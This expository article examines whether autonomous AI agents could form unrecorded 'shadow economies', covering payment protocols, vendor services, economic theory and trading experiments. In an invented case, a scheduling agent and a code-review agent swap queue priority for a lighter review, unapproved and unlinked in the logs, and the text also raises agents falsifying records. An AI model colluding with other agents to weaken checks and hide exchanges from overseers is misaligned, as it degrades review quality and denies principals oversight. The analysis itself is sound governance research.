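# Shadow economies among autonomous software agents: evidence and governance

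## What a shadow economy of software agents would be

A shadow economy of software agents is exchange among programs that has real consequences but that the people responsible for overseeing the programs neither record nor see. It became a practical concern in 2025 and 2026, when payment companies and cloud providers began to equip programs to hold money, pay for services and hire other programs without a person approving each step. Such transactions need not be hidden. For example, an agent trades openly when it buys a weather forecast for a tenth of a cent, within a limit its owner set, and the purchase appears in the owner's log. The harder question is whether agents also form their own exchange structures, which no authority designed or records, and how anyone could tell.

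### Agents, principals and operators

An agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without someone approving each step. Most agents today run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can also use tools such as a browser, a database or a payment account. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The operator is whoever runs one or more agents and controls their accounts.

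The principal and the operator are often the same party, as when a trader runs forty bots with their own money. They differ when a firm runs a shopping assistant for a million customers. Each customer is then a principal and the firm is the operator, and the customer and the firm may want different things from the same agent. When software agents are both buyer and seller, the exchange is part of a machine-to-machine economy, whether or not anyone is watching.

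Economists mostly use "shadow economy" for paid work and trade that people hide from the state, usually to avoid tax, social contributions or labour rules. "Informal economy" overlaps with it but refers more to small unregistered businesses, many of which hide nothing; a street vendor without a licence may trade in full view of the police. The international rules for national accounts treat illegal production, such as the sale of banned drugs, as a separate category. A plumber who mends a boiler for undeclared cash sells a lawful service, but the tax office has no record of it. Conversely, a bank may hold complete records of a payment that turns out to be a bribe.

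Whether an exchange breaks a rule is separate from whether anyone responsible knows about it. With agents, the question of knowledge probably has to come first, because no rule yet covers much of what they might trade with each other. People in a shadow economy generally intend to hide their dealings, whereas an exchange between agents can go unrecorded simply because nobody built a log for it. The overseer who doesn't know about the exchange may be the state, but it may also be an employer, a platform, an auditor or the agent's own principal.

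### Three tests

An exchange between agents is part of a shadow economy if it meets three conditions, called here the consequence test, the approval test and the record test.

An exchange meets the consequence test if it changes what the parties can later do. Money counts, as do data, computing time, access to a system, and a favour that the other side will return. If two chatbots sell each other a kingdom in a role-play, they exchange only words and fail the test, unless one of them also gains something it can use later, such as a password it did not have before. The condition matters most on platforms where agents post to one another, because agents there can easily talk about trading without exchanging anything.

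An exchange meets the approval test if no person approved that particular transaction. A general budget does not count as approval, because someone who gives an agent fifty dollars a day has agreed to a limit and may never learn what the agent bought.

An exchange meets the record test if those responsible for oversight have no usable record of it. A record is usable only if an overseer can find it, recognise it as an exchange, and connect it with somebody accountable for it. The result can differ between overseers, since a payment that is obvious to the operator may be invisible to the principal or to a tax authority.

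An exchange could meet all three conditions and still not be the agents' own doing. The operator may have scripted it, or a person may have just typed the instruction. Attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an action, needs separate evidence, and much of what people call agent commerce is doubtful on this point.

### Three cases

When a user asks an assistant to buy a paperback, the purchase is ordinary retail under the tests above. It has consequences, because money leaves the user's account, but it does not meet the other conditions. In the payment feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in autumn 2026, the user authorises each purchase with a fingerprint or face scan, according to Cointelegraph's *OpenAI launches AI payments in ChatGPT with Visa, Mastercard and Amex*. OpenAI plans to allow purchases within preset limits later, without approval of each one. The user would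 then no longer be involved in each transaction, but it would still appear in the bookshop's and card network's records and on the user's statement. The MIT researcher Christian Catalini, quoted by Tech Times, describes most agents today as language models with a credit card and calls the result "assisted checkout".

A research agent might buy freight prices from a second agent several hundred times an hour, paying a fraction of a cent each time. Both sides get something they lacked, and no person could sensibly approve each query. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026), which introduced a payment service from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, describes this arrangement. The developer sets a spending limit for the session, and the agent then pays as it works without asking permission. The record test is harder to apply. A developer who uses the Amazon service gets every transaction in the same logs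 as the rest of the agent's activity. An operator who gives an agent only a payment account elsewhere may keep no log, and an outside authority may then have only the record left by the payment itself.

The last case is invented and involves no money. At one company, one agent allots server time and another reviews changes to the company's code. The scheduling agent moves the reviewer's jobs to the front of the queue, and the reviewing agent passes the scheduler's changes after a lighter check. Each gets something it would otherwise have had to wait for or go without. Nobody approved the exchange. The company's logs record the queue change and the code approval, but as routine events in separate systems, with nothing to link them. The case meets all three conditions. It may well break no law, although the company is worse off because the code was reviewed less carefully. Experiments and observation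 would have to establish whether agents do anything like this, but the example shows that a shadow economy could exist without any means of payment, and that monitoring payments alone could miss it.

### How an agent pays

For agents that do use money, the record test turns on what a payment leaves behind, and that depends on the machinery.

A wallet is an account on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain and no single party can rewrite. Whoever holds the wallet's secret key controls the money. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) compares this key with the credentials that programs use for ordinary web services, which an issuer can restrict or revoke. Holding a blockchain key is more like holding cash, and a payment cannot be reversed once it is final. A valid signature therefore proves only that the signer had the key, whether the signer was an agent,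 its operator or a thief.

Most agent wallets hold stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The most common in this setting is USDC, from the company Circle. With stablecoins, agents avoid the price swings of other cryptocurrencies and can make payments too small to be practical by card.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, the protocol that connects wallets to the web, in 2025. It is named after an old status code, one of the numbers web servers send in response to every request, such as 404 for a missing page. The designers of the web's basic protocol reserved 402 for "Payment Required" but never settled how anyone should pay. Coinbase's *How it works* and the *x402 Specification v2* specify the following sequence.

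1. The agent requests something from a server, say a table of freight prices.
2. The server replies "402 Payment Required" and attaches its terms: the price, the token and blockchain it accepts, the wallet to pay, and a time limit. The sample in the specification sets a price of 10,000 units of USDC, which is one cent, and allows 60 seconds.
3. The agent's software signs an authorisation and sends the request again with the authorisation attached. The signed message names the paying wallet, the receiving wallet, the amount, the times between which it is valid, and a random number that prevents anyone from using it twice. No money has moved yet.
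4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf. The facilitator checks the signature, the payer's balance, the amount and the time window, compares the authorisation with the seller's terms, and simulates the transfer to make sure it would succeed.
5. The server does the work and asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, pays the network fee and reports back with a transaction number. One completed payment on the ledger is a settlement.
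6. The server delivers the table along with confirmation of the payment.

The seller takes a small risk because it does the work before the money arrives. The buyer also takes a risk, because its payment is final before it sees the table and the sequence has no step for a refund if the table is useless. At a cent per purchase, neither risk may matter much. Sellers can also use a variant in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the server charges for actual use, so the buying agent does not know the exact price when it signs.

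According to Cloudflare's *x402*, a buyer needs only a wallet, with no account, password or registration. The guide lists apps operated by people, AI agents and any other program as possible buyers, so an x402 payment alone is not evidence that an agent chose to buy something. The specification also leaves budget management out of scope. Any spending limit has to come from the wallet software or the company that hosts the agent, and a careless operator can run an agent without one.

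A person reading the ledger can see that one wallet paid another a cent at a certain moment, but not what the cent bought or on whose behalf. The signed authorisation contains two wallet addresses, an amount, two times and a random number. The web address and description of what is for sale are in another part of the message, which the blockchain transfer does not use. The facilitator may see more, because the message it receives can include the address of the purchased resource. But Cloudflare describes facilitators as optional, and a seller can check and settle payments itself.

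Even the bare ledger entry may be missing. Circle offers a form of x402 payment in which its own system collects many signed authorisations and settles only the net positions in bulk, which saves the network fee on each tiny payment. If two agents paid each other nearly equal sums all day, they would leave little trace of it on the blockchain, although Circle would have processed every authorisation. A record of the research agent's purchase of freight prices therefore nearly always exists somewhere, but whether it is usable depends on who holds it. An operator can have full documentation of a purchase when the record available to a tax inspector is close to meaningless.

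Two other systems address what x402 leaves open. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds proof of permission. Under the *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, one signed "mandate" shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket, and a linked mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. The user can sign for the exact purchase or sign a set of constraints in advance and let the agent complete the deal within them. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), drafted for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, adds a public directory that gives each agent a lasting identity and records feedback from past clients and independent checks on its work.

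AP2 and ERC-8004 help an overseer only where agents use them. The AP2 text does not currently cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another, so the chain of permission is least developed where agents hire other agents. The ERC-8004 draft treats payment separately, and an agent can pay over x402 without appearing in any registry.

### What companies sell in late 2026

By the second half of 2026, a card network, a cryptocurrency exchange and a cloud company were each offering a payment service for agents. Mastercard (2026) announced Agent Pay for Machines on 10 June, with more than 30 partner companies. The service gives each agent a credential, enforces the spending rules that the agent's business has set, and settles payments through cards, bank accounts or stablecoins. In Mastercard's example, a person opening a flower shop tells an agent to build the shop's web presence. The agent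 buys a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages from different providers, within one budget, and the owner approves none of the purchases separately.

The cryptocurrency exchange OKX followed on 30 June with a marketplace where agents can hire and pay one another, as PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reported. Developers list agents with their services and prices, and agents post work and look for an agent to do it. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) adds that complex jobs settle through escrow, which holds the money until the work arrives, while standard services charge per call.

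Amazon's service came out of its trial phase on 18 August, according to AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). When the trial began, Stripe, whose subsidiary Privy supplies some of the wallets, said the things an agent could pay for included web content, data services and other agents. The service supports both x402 and a rival, the Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe developed with the blockchain project Tempo. In April, Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) described x402 as one of at least two standards competing for this trade. Many of the large companies have backed more than one. The body that now governs x402 had 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google, Amazon Web Services and Stripe, when the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 14 July that it was in operation.

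All of this is evidence of supply, which shows that companies expect a market, or at least do not want to miss one, but shows very little about whether agents are trading. The directory that Amazon offered with its trial listed over 10,000 paid services, but a listing is only an offer and is easy to make. Weiss (2026) noted in *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments* that payments by agents were still a fraction of ordinary commerce. Mastercard's chief product officer, Jorn Lambert, told Weiss that he did not expect the new service to be a huge source of revenue in the following year, and that he was less sure of machine-to-machine payments than of chatbots that shop for people. *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*, a later report by The Paypers, described a completed pilot of the service in Singapore, in which an AI agent bought digital services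 within limits that a business had set.

That pilot also shows that these companies are selling traceability as well as speed. Mastercard's service produces an auditable record of each transaction and lets the merchant identify the business behind the agent, and Amazon's writes each payment into the developer's logs. An agent that pays through either service leaves its operator a much fuller record than one with only a wallet. Neither service would record a trade made without payment, such as a place in a server queue for a lenient code review.

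## Why agents might trade among themselves: the theory

Economists explain trade by differences in what people hold, need and can do. This reasoning doesn't require the traders to be human, so it gives some grounds for expecting agents to trade as well. Explaining why they would form a shadow economy also requires an argument about the burdens of using official channels.

### Specialisation, scarcity and cheap bargaining

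Suppose agent A needs one minute of computing time to search a legal archive and three minutes to translate a page, while agent B needs six minutes for the search and four for the translation. Each must do one search and one translation. Working alone, A spends four minutes and B spends ten. If A does both searches and B does both translations, A spends two minutes and B spends eight. Each saves two minutes, even though A is faster at both tasks. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it means that an agent can gain by trading with a less capable one.

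The argument is weaker for software in one respect, because many agents run on the same few language models and an operator who likes A's work can start a second copy of A. Differences in access to tools and data are harder to copy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out that a research question may depend on tools, simulators or data that one organisation owns, and they expect research agents to need a way to compensate each other for access. They also expect rewards to lead agents to specialise. If one agent answers a user with the help of three others, and credit passes back along the chain according to what each contributed, each has a reason to improve its own part and leave the rest alone.

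Scarcity can produce trade even between identical agents. In one scenario from the same paper, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for different users. One accepts compensation from the other for giving way, and can spend it on a later request that matters more to its user. In another, a robot asks a second robot to do a job nearby and offers to cover its time and energy. The second robot can pay an online agent, which knows where the other robots are, for information that helps it judge whether the price is fair.

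People pass up most gains of this size, because nobody wants to spend five minutes haggling over two cents. Programs can exchange offers far faster, and Tomašev and colleagues think "high-frequency negotiation" may become as important as high-frequency trading is in finance. There is some evidence that language models can bargain competently: *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey written for economists, cites experiments by Deng and colleagues in which the models' bargaining broadly matched the theory of alternating offers. If bargaining becomes cheap enough, agents could profitably make many trades too small for a person to consider.

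### Why some of the trade would go unrecorded

Suppose a swap is worth three cents to two agents together. The approved route costs five cents in fees and waiting time, while a private arrangement costs one cent, including the risk that the other side fails to deliver. The swap isn't worth making through the approved route, but it leaves the agents a gain of two cents if they make it privately. More generally, if the official route costs c and the side arrangement costs s, an exchange with a joint gain between s and c is worth making only off the record. Whenever s is lower than c, agents also have a reason to move exchanges worth more than c off the record. Each new fee, delay or approval step raises c.

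Agents may leave trades unlogged without trying to hide them. Hadfield and Koh note that developers typically train agents for narrow goals, such as serving as many customers as possible. Failing to log a trade doesn't hurt an agent's performance on that goal unless its developer made logging part of it.

The payment systems described in the previous section are designed to make tiny purchases cheap, so fees alone may no longer give an agent much reason to avoid them. This weakens the argument for goods that agents can buy. The argument still applies to permissions that a company would never sell at any price, such as a lighter code review, because agents have no official way to buy them. If the theory is right, unrecorded exchange should involve such permissions more than data or computing time that an agent can buy openly for a cent.

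Whoever delivers first in a side arrangement cannot go to court if the other side fails to deliver. People in organisations manage with what economists call relational contracts, informal understandings that hold because both sides expect to deal with each other again. Agents that meet repeatedly might do the same. Hadfield and Koh also suggest that agents, unlike people, could read each other's source code before deciding. Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs able to do this can sustain cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. For example, a program might cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. Agents built on commercial language models usually cannot show each other their full code or hidden instructions, so repeated dealing seems the more plausible basis for cooperation for now.

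### The barter problem in numbers

Agents without money can swap directly only if each has what the other wants. Economists call this condition a coincidence of wants, and it is rare.

If n agents each hold one good and each want one other agent's good, chosen at random, the chance that A wants B's good is 1/(n−1). The chance that B wants A's is the same, so any given pair matches with probability 1/(n−1)². There are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is n/(2(n−1)), which is about one half when n is large. Each match serves two agents, so direct swaps satisfy about one agent on average, whether the market has a hundred members or a million.

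Longer loops help somewhat. A might give to B, B to C and C to A, even though no two of them could have swapped. In a large market, allowing loops of three satisfies about one more agent on average, as does each further increase in length until the loops become long relative to the market. The total number of satisfied agents grows roughly with the square root of n.

| Agents in the market | Expected matching pairs | Agents served by direct swaps | Agents served by loops of any length, including swaps |
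|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 125 |

Fast software could instantly find every barter loop that exists, but most agents would not be part of one. Barter would therefore serve only 12 agents in 100, and about 1 in 100 in the largest market shown.

With money, a seller no longer has to want anything the buyer has. In a market of 100 agents with one good each, about 63 of the goods have at least one taker, and with enough money in circulation each of those can go to an agent that wants it. The other 37 goods have no buyer, so their holders have to pay for what they want out of earlier earnings. If the goods are digital, and a seller can supply the same data to ten buyers, all 100 agents can get what they want as long as they can pay.

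Credit serves much the same purpose. B takes A's good now and owes A something later. If other agents accept B's promise as payment, the promise is close to money. But credit requires a trustworthy record of who owes what, and Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might be able to erase or falsify their records. They cite work by Pei in which cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can manipulate records, but sometimes survives among such players with a medium lifespan.

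The calculation also assumes that each agent wants only one good. If each agent would accept any of w goods, the expected number of matching pairs is w² times larger. In a market of 100 agents with ten acceptable goods each, that gives about 50 pairs, some of which share an agent. Two agents in the same company that need server time, reviews and data access all day may nearly always find something to swap. This is why the scheduling and code-reviewing agents in the previous section's invented case needed no money.

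### What simulated agents learned about money

Well before language models, the economists Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1990) tested whether simple programs could learn to use money without understanding it. Their paper, *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy*, started from a model by Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright. In *Search for a Theory of Money*, Kiyotaki and Wright (1990) recall that economists had long regarded exchange as the essential function of money. Models like theirs derive that function from the search for trading partners.

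There are three goods and three types of agent. Type 1 consumes good 1 and produces good 2, type 2 consumes good 2 and produces good 3, and type 3 consumes good 3 and produces good 1. No two agents want each other's product, so trade can only start if an agent accepts a good it doesn't consume in order to trade it later. An agent can store one unit at a time. In the main version, storage costs 0.1 per period for good 1, 1 for good 2 and 20 for good 3, and consuming the right good brings a benefit of 100. Each period the program pairs all 150 agents at random, and a pair swaps goods if both agents propose it.

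The agents began without knowing any of these costs or benefits. They had 72 trading rules, such as "if holding good 2 and meeting good 1, offer to trade", and 12 rules about when to consume. Every rule started with a score of zero. When several rules fitted a situation, the agent followed the one with the highest score, and that score then moved towards the average return the rule had earned. Consumption rules passed part of their earnings back to the trading rules that had made the consumption possible, so a swap with no immediate benefit could still gain credit for later consumption.

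By period 1,000, the agents were using good 1 as money. Type 2 agents had no use for good 1 themselves, but they accepted it from type 3 agents in return for good 3, then traded it to type 1 agents for the good they wanted. About 51 percent of type 2 agents held good 1 at any time, against a theoretical prediction of 50 percent.

In another version, the researchers gave 48 agents a token that nobody could consume and that had no storage cost. All three types learned to accept it, and by period 1,250 between 21 and 46 percent of each type held one. This happened only after the researchers had raised the storage cost of every ordinary good. With the original costs, the simulation did not settle down, probably because good 1 was nearly as convenient as the token.

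The choice of money also depended on how the agents learned. When the researchers raised the benefit of consumption to 500, theory predicted that patient type 1 agents would accept the expensive good 3 as well, because they could soon pass it on. The simulated agents did not settle into that pattern, but Marimon and Miller found it in 25 of 30 runs using a different learning method on the same economy.

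QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a modern reconstruction with published code, reproduced the main result, with holdings within three percentage points of those predicted. QuantEcon also warns that some runs settle into a pattern with little trade when agents start from random rules.

These simulations are good evidence that a medium of exchange can arise without any participant planning it. They are weaker evidence about whether today's agents would invent one. All agents of a type shared a single set of rules, so the simulation had 3 learners, not 150. The agents had no firm, credit or dollars, and the researchers issued the token. An agent built on a language model, by contrast, has been trained on many descriptions of money and could propose a token in its first message.

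*Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (Ferraciolli and Araújo, 2025) makes a more basic criticism, that most simulations of this kind show only how one commodity among several becomes generally accepted. Many sociologists and some economists see money as a system of debts in a common unit of account, often backed by a state that demands taxes in that unit. On this view, one would expect agents to keep a tally of favours owed before they passed any token around. There is also some historical evidence for the commodity view. *Heraclitean Dialectical Concept Space* (2026) recounts R. A. Radford's description of how cigarettes became the normal currency in prisoner-of-war camps during the Second World War, while direct barter continued. The disagreement affects how to look for a shadow economy, because a search for circulating tokens would miss a shared file of debts.

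### Planned or unplanned, sealed or open

Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if somebody designed it for a purpose, and emergent if it grew out of many separate decisions to use agents. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy can affect each other.

The 1990 simulation was intentional and impermeable, since economists built it and nothing in it could leave the computer. Anthropic's Project Deal was intentional and permeable. According to futurescouting's *Machines that decide, negotiate, and pay*, 69 of the company's employees each had an agent trade for them in a closed marketplace, then handed over real goods worth about 4,000 dollars. An emergent and impermeable economy is harder to find. One could arise on a sealed test server if agents put there to write code began to swap storage space for help with their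 tasks. It would disappear when the test ended. An emergent and permeable economy would form if purchases of freight prices like those in the previous section were repeated among thousands of firms that never agreed on a common design.

Tomašev and colleagues expect this last combination unless somebody intervenes, though they assume this more than they prove it. Companies are adopting agents quickly, and shared standards such as Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol let agents connect to each other and to outside tools, so an economy can form without anyone planning it. It is likely to be permeable because an agent that cannot book a real room or buy real computing time has little value. An emergent and fully permeable agent economy would be agents taking part in the human one.

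They call permeability a collective property, because it results from human choices but no single actor controls it. In a made-up example, ten firms each decide whether to connect their agents to the outside. Connecting earns a firm 3, but the added risk that a crisis will spread costs all ten firms 1 each. Each firm is therefore 2 better off if it connects, whatever the others do. But if all ten connect, each gains 3 and loses 10, so they would all be better off if none had connected.

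The conclusion depends on the size of the spillover. If each connection cost every firm only 0.1, all ten would be better off connected. Tomašev and colleagues worry that the spillover could be large, and point to the 2010 flash crash in share prices as a warning.

Classifying an agent economy as emergent or planned does not show whether it is a shadow economy, because either kind can have complete records or none. Permeability bears more directly on the consequence test, since exchange inside a sealed system changes little outside it.

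### Shared operators, ordinary money and borrowed goals

An operator who runs forty agents can tell them what to do, so they don't need to charge each other. Economists have long explained firms similarly: instructions replace bargaining because bargaining takes time and money. Hadfield and Koh think AI could take this much further, because agents can share information almost instantly and a designer can in principle remove any incentive to shirk. The economy could then shift from many specialised companies to a few very large ones. Agents would do more of the work, but a smaller share of it would pass through markets.

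This objection is strong where the agents pursue one goal, but weaker where a company has given them separate targets. A scheduling agent judged on throughput and a reviewing agent judged on speed have something to offer each other, even though they belong to the same firm. Hadfield and Koh report that learning agents cooperated better when Haupt and colleagues let them write formal contracts with one another, and they ask whether money or record-keeping might have a similar effect inside firms. Whether or not the agents share a goal, payments among wallets with one operator are poor evidence of a market, since the operator may only be moving its own money.

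Agents do not seem to need a currency of their own, because an agent with a stablecoin wallet already has something that sellers accept and does not need to barter. Tomašev and colleagues discuss special currencies for agents, but as something people might introduce to insulate the human economy. Agents have more reason to improvise when they cannot use ordinary money, either because they have no wallet or because nobody is allowed to sell what they need. The theory therefore predicts that agents will use dollars in open markets and trade favours inside organisations, and that they are unlikely to create their own tokens.

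Agents can trade whenever each furthers its goal by giving up one thing for another. They don't need to want computing time for itself, just as a purchasing clerk buys steel for a company without having any personal use for it. The last objection, from an essay in Mises Wire, a free-market publication, is that people set agents' goals much as planners set production targets. On this view, agents that negotiate are carrying out those targets, which looks like exchange but lacks the discovery that makes markets valuable. But prices can reveal facts that no principal knew beforehand, such as which servers are about to be busy.

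The objection is stronger as a point about attribution. If an operator's goal leads straight to a trade, it makes little sense to say that the agent chose to enter a market. But it is uncertain how closely agents keep to their given goals. Hadfield and Koh cite one study in which language models behaved as if they had consistent preferences and another that disputes whether those preferences are stable or easy to steer. The experiments in the next section test some of these predictions directly.

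### Why market theorems may not carry over

Even if agents trade widely, the results may not resemble those of a healthy human market. Economists have proved that, under strict conditions, a competitive market reaches a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Hadfield and Koh ask what happens to this result when agents choose on people's behalf, starting from the fact that no one can fully specify a person's preferences.

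An agent with incomplete instructions will sometimes buy the wrong thing, which harms its principal just as the principal's own mistake would. Such mistakes can also distort prices, so that they no longer reflect what people want. Hadfield and Koh show that this distortion disappears when each buyer is too small to move the price much and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

The assumption that agents' errors are independent is doubtful. Suppose that 1,000 agents judge what a product is worth to their principals, with a typical error of 10 dollars. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, the average judgement is typically off by about 32 cents. If a quarter of the variance comes from a flaw that all the agents share, the average is typically off by about 5 dollars, and adding more agents barely reduces the error. Shared flaws are likely when many firms use copies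 of the same model. The effect on buyers can be good or bad, though, since Hadfield and Koh also cite a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' imperfect choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off.

Bargaining that takes little time or effort can also go wrong. A principal often does better with a negotiator who is less eager to reach a deal, and a program's eagerness is much easier to adjust than a person's. If both principals choose stubborn agents, the agents may fail to agree on trades that would have helped both sides. Hadfield and Koh call this a possible race to the bottom.

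The proof also assumes that trades do not harm outsiders, and that people can rely on property and contract law. The swap of queue time for a lenient review breaks the first assumption, because it harms the company, which is not a party to the trade. On the second, Hadfield and Koh point out that legal systems identify and register people and companies but largely lack comparable arrangements for agents. Unrecorded exchanges meet the proof's conditions even less well.

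## Experiments on whether agents start to trade

In theory, agents have reasons to trade, but it is unclear from the theory whether they would work out how. Researchers have tested this mostly in simulated worlds, where the experimenters always have to supply something: goods, a way to hand them over, and sometimes money or a complete market. The more the experimenters supply, the less a trade reveals about the agents. If agents are given a shop with a price list, their purchases are no evidence that they would have opened a shop themselves.

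### Learning to barter by trial and error

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Johanson, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind started with agents that had no information about trade, or even about what their own actions did. The agents learned by reinforcement, a form of trial and error in which a program does more of whatever has earned it reward, and were not language models. The researchers placed ten agents at a time on a map of apple and banana trees. Half were "apple farmers", which could pick apples instantly but had only a 5 percent chance per step of picking bananas. They earned 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. For the other half, the "banana farmers", these figures were reversed.

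Each agent could display an offer, such as one apple for two bananas, with up to three of each fruit. When two agents within four squares of each other displayed compatible offers, the software swapped the fruit at once. Over about 800,000 games per agent, the farmers learned to specialise and trade. They settled on three apples for three bananas when there were equal numbers of each tree, and three apples for two bananas when there were twice as many apple trees.

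Prices also came to differ by region. The researchers built a map with walls separating an apple-rich region, a mixed middle region and a banana-rich region. When the walls were too thick to trade across, agents traded three apples for one banana in the apple-rich region and one apple for three bananas in the banana-rich region. Thinner walls, which agents could trade across but not walk through, brought the prices closer together. Without walls, the price was the same across the map.

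When the researchers kept the thin walls and cut the number of trees in the middle region to a quarter, some agents there became merchants, buying fruit to resell it. They sold two apples for three bananas at one wall and bought three apples for one banana at the other, so an agent that ate nothing on the way could turn two apples into nine. Five of the eight agents trained in the middle region learned to do this. On average, apple farmers in the region bought 37 percent of the apples they obtained and picked the rest.

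Johanson and colleagues changed seemingly minor details of the world one by one and found that all of this depended on them.

| Change to the world or the agents | Effect on trade |
|---|---|
| No penalty for going hungry | Virtually no trade |
| No hunger penalty, and farmers unable to pick the other fruit | Trade appeared, but later |
| Dropping fruit or giving it away, in place of offers | No trade |
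| An older learning method (A2C) | No trade |
| Walking four times as costly | Trade largely disappeared |
| Offers built up one fruit at a time | Trade in only 4 of 14 runs |
| Swaps only when two offers matched exactly | Little or no trade in 4 of 14 runs |

The hunger penalty gave agents a reason to carry spare fruit. Without it, they ate whatever they picked and had little left to experiment with. Apple farmers also spent much of their time slowly picking bananas for themselves.

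The agents' failure to trade by dropping and giving goods is more relevant to shadow economies. An agent that hands over an apple gains nothing unless the other agent has already learned to give something back, so neither starts. The original offers avoided this problem because the software made both transfers together and ruled out theft. Agents in a side arrangement have no such protection. However, a language model already has a concept of a swap, so it may not have the same difficulty starting to trade.

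Johanson and colleagues deliberately left out money because they regarded currency as a human discovery and did not want to build it in. Money was also unnecessary in their world, which had only two goods and two kinds of farmer, so every apple farmer had what every banana farmer wanted.

### Barter, promises and a ready-made exchange

Imas and Krishnan tested language-model agents in a setting where barter is harder. Each agent starts with its own good, wants one particular other good, and can take one action per round. It succeeds if it ends up with the good it wants. Very small groups succeeded by bargaining directly. With 8 to 12 agents, the success rate fell below 50 percent.

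Imas and Krishnan then added help in stages. A central planner, meant to give the agents an overview of the whole market, improved results only slightly. Next, agents were allowed to issue IOUs. A few more trades went through, but the IOUs never circulated as money, even though the models could explain in conversation that using them this way would be sensible. Finally, the experimenters supplied an exchange with money, where agents could post bids and offers, and the success rate rose to 100 percent. In a run with eight agents, the exchange handled 23 incoming and 23 outgoing messages.

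It is less clear that money made the difference. If each agent held a single unit of its good, everyone could succeed only if each good had exactly one taker. The agents would then form closed loops, and a competent planner could have moved every good to its taker without money. In that case, the planner's poor results show that the models coordinated badly, but are weak evidence about the limits of barter. The exchange also introduced a common money together with a rule for matching bids with offers, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

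Imas and Krishnan conclude that an efficient agent economy needs someone to design its institutions. In *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, they extend the argument to matching problems such as dating. They find that AI can improve matches by drawing out people's preferences, but that markets are still needed when everyone has their own agent.

Changing the matching rule alone can have a large effect. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) kept the values and costs of four buyers and four sellers, all language models, the same and changed only the rules of exchange. The buyers valued the good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades with a total gain of 120. Chupilkin ran 40 markets of five periods under each rule, divided equally among four models.

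| Rule of exchange | Share of possible gain achieved | Trades per period (best: 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Call market: sealed bids and asks, matched centrally | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Continuous auction: agents arrive in turn and accept or post offers | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Sellers post prices, buyers choose | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Buyers post prices, sellers choose | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Random pairs, one proposal from each side | 56.4% | 1.91 |

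The rules also determined how buyers and sellers split the gain. Buyers took 83.7 percent of it when sellers posted the prices, but only 14.3 percent when buyers posted them. Whichever side posted the prices tended to set them generously for the other side.

The ranking of the rules differed from model to model. Gemini achieved the full gain in the call market and 81 percent in pairs, but only 35 percent in the continuous auction. Claude Sonnet achieved 81 percent in the continuous auction and 33 percent in pairs. An experimenter who tried only one rule could have judged either model a good or a poor trader, depending on the rule.

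A private deal between two agents most resembles the random pairs, which missed over two-fifths of the possible gain. This suggests that agents trading outside the organised market lose out by having fewer partners to choose from, as well as risking that the other side fails to deliver. The figure may exaggerate that loss, because each side could make only one proposal, while real agents could keep haggling. The market was also tiny, and the models date from 2025.

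### Six agents that must earn their keep

In the experiments so far, the researchers set the agents up to trade. Zhang and Shang (2026) tried to avoid this in *AI Agent Economics*. Their agents could work, send messages, vote and transfer resources, but nobody assigned them roles as buyers or sellers or told them to help, bargain or compete. The study covers 24 separate worlds, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek models. Each world ran for up to 25 simulated days and had six agents that began in identical positions.

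The agents run on a resource called energy. Each agent loses a small amount for every call to its language model and a fixed amount every day. It gains energy by solving tasks it receives, and agents can also send energy to each other. Only solving tasks creates new energy, since transfers just move it between agents. An agent whose balance reaches zero drops out permanently.

Each agent started with 38 units and paid 3 units a day plus 0.08 per model call. In the 12 main worlds, an agent made about 23 calls a day, so one without income would have lasted about eight days. Three tasks came up each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and the best-paid one covered about another week of expenses. The tasks were real security puzzles from Google's public hacking contests, and an automatic checker graded the answers. The puzzles were hard, and agents in the main worlds solved only 62 in total and survived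 for fewer than half of the possible days.

Zhang and Shang first ran one additional world without paid tasks. It kept the energy charges, messages, elections and transfer function, and an elected leader chose packs of resources from a public supply. The six agents exchanged 83 messages but made no transfers. In the 12 main worlds, which had paid work, agents made 86 transfers.

Zhang and Shang infer that production explains the difference, but one world is weak evidence, especially as 2 of the 12 worlds with paid work also had no transfers. The agents without work also dropped out for a different reason. They used up a separate quota of model calls while they still had energy, so a gift of energy could not have kept them running.

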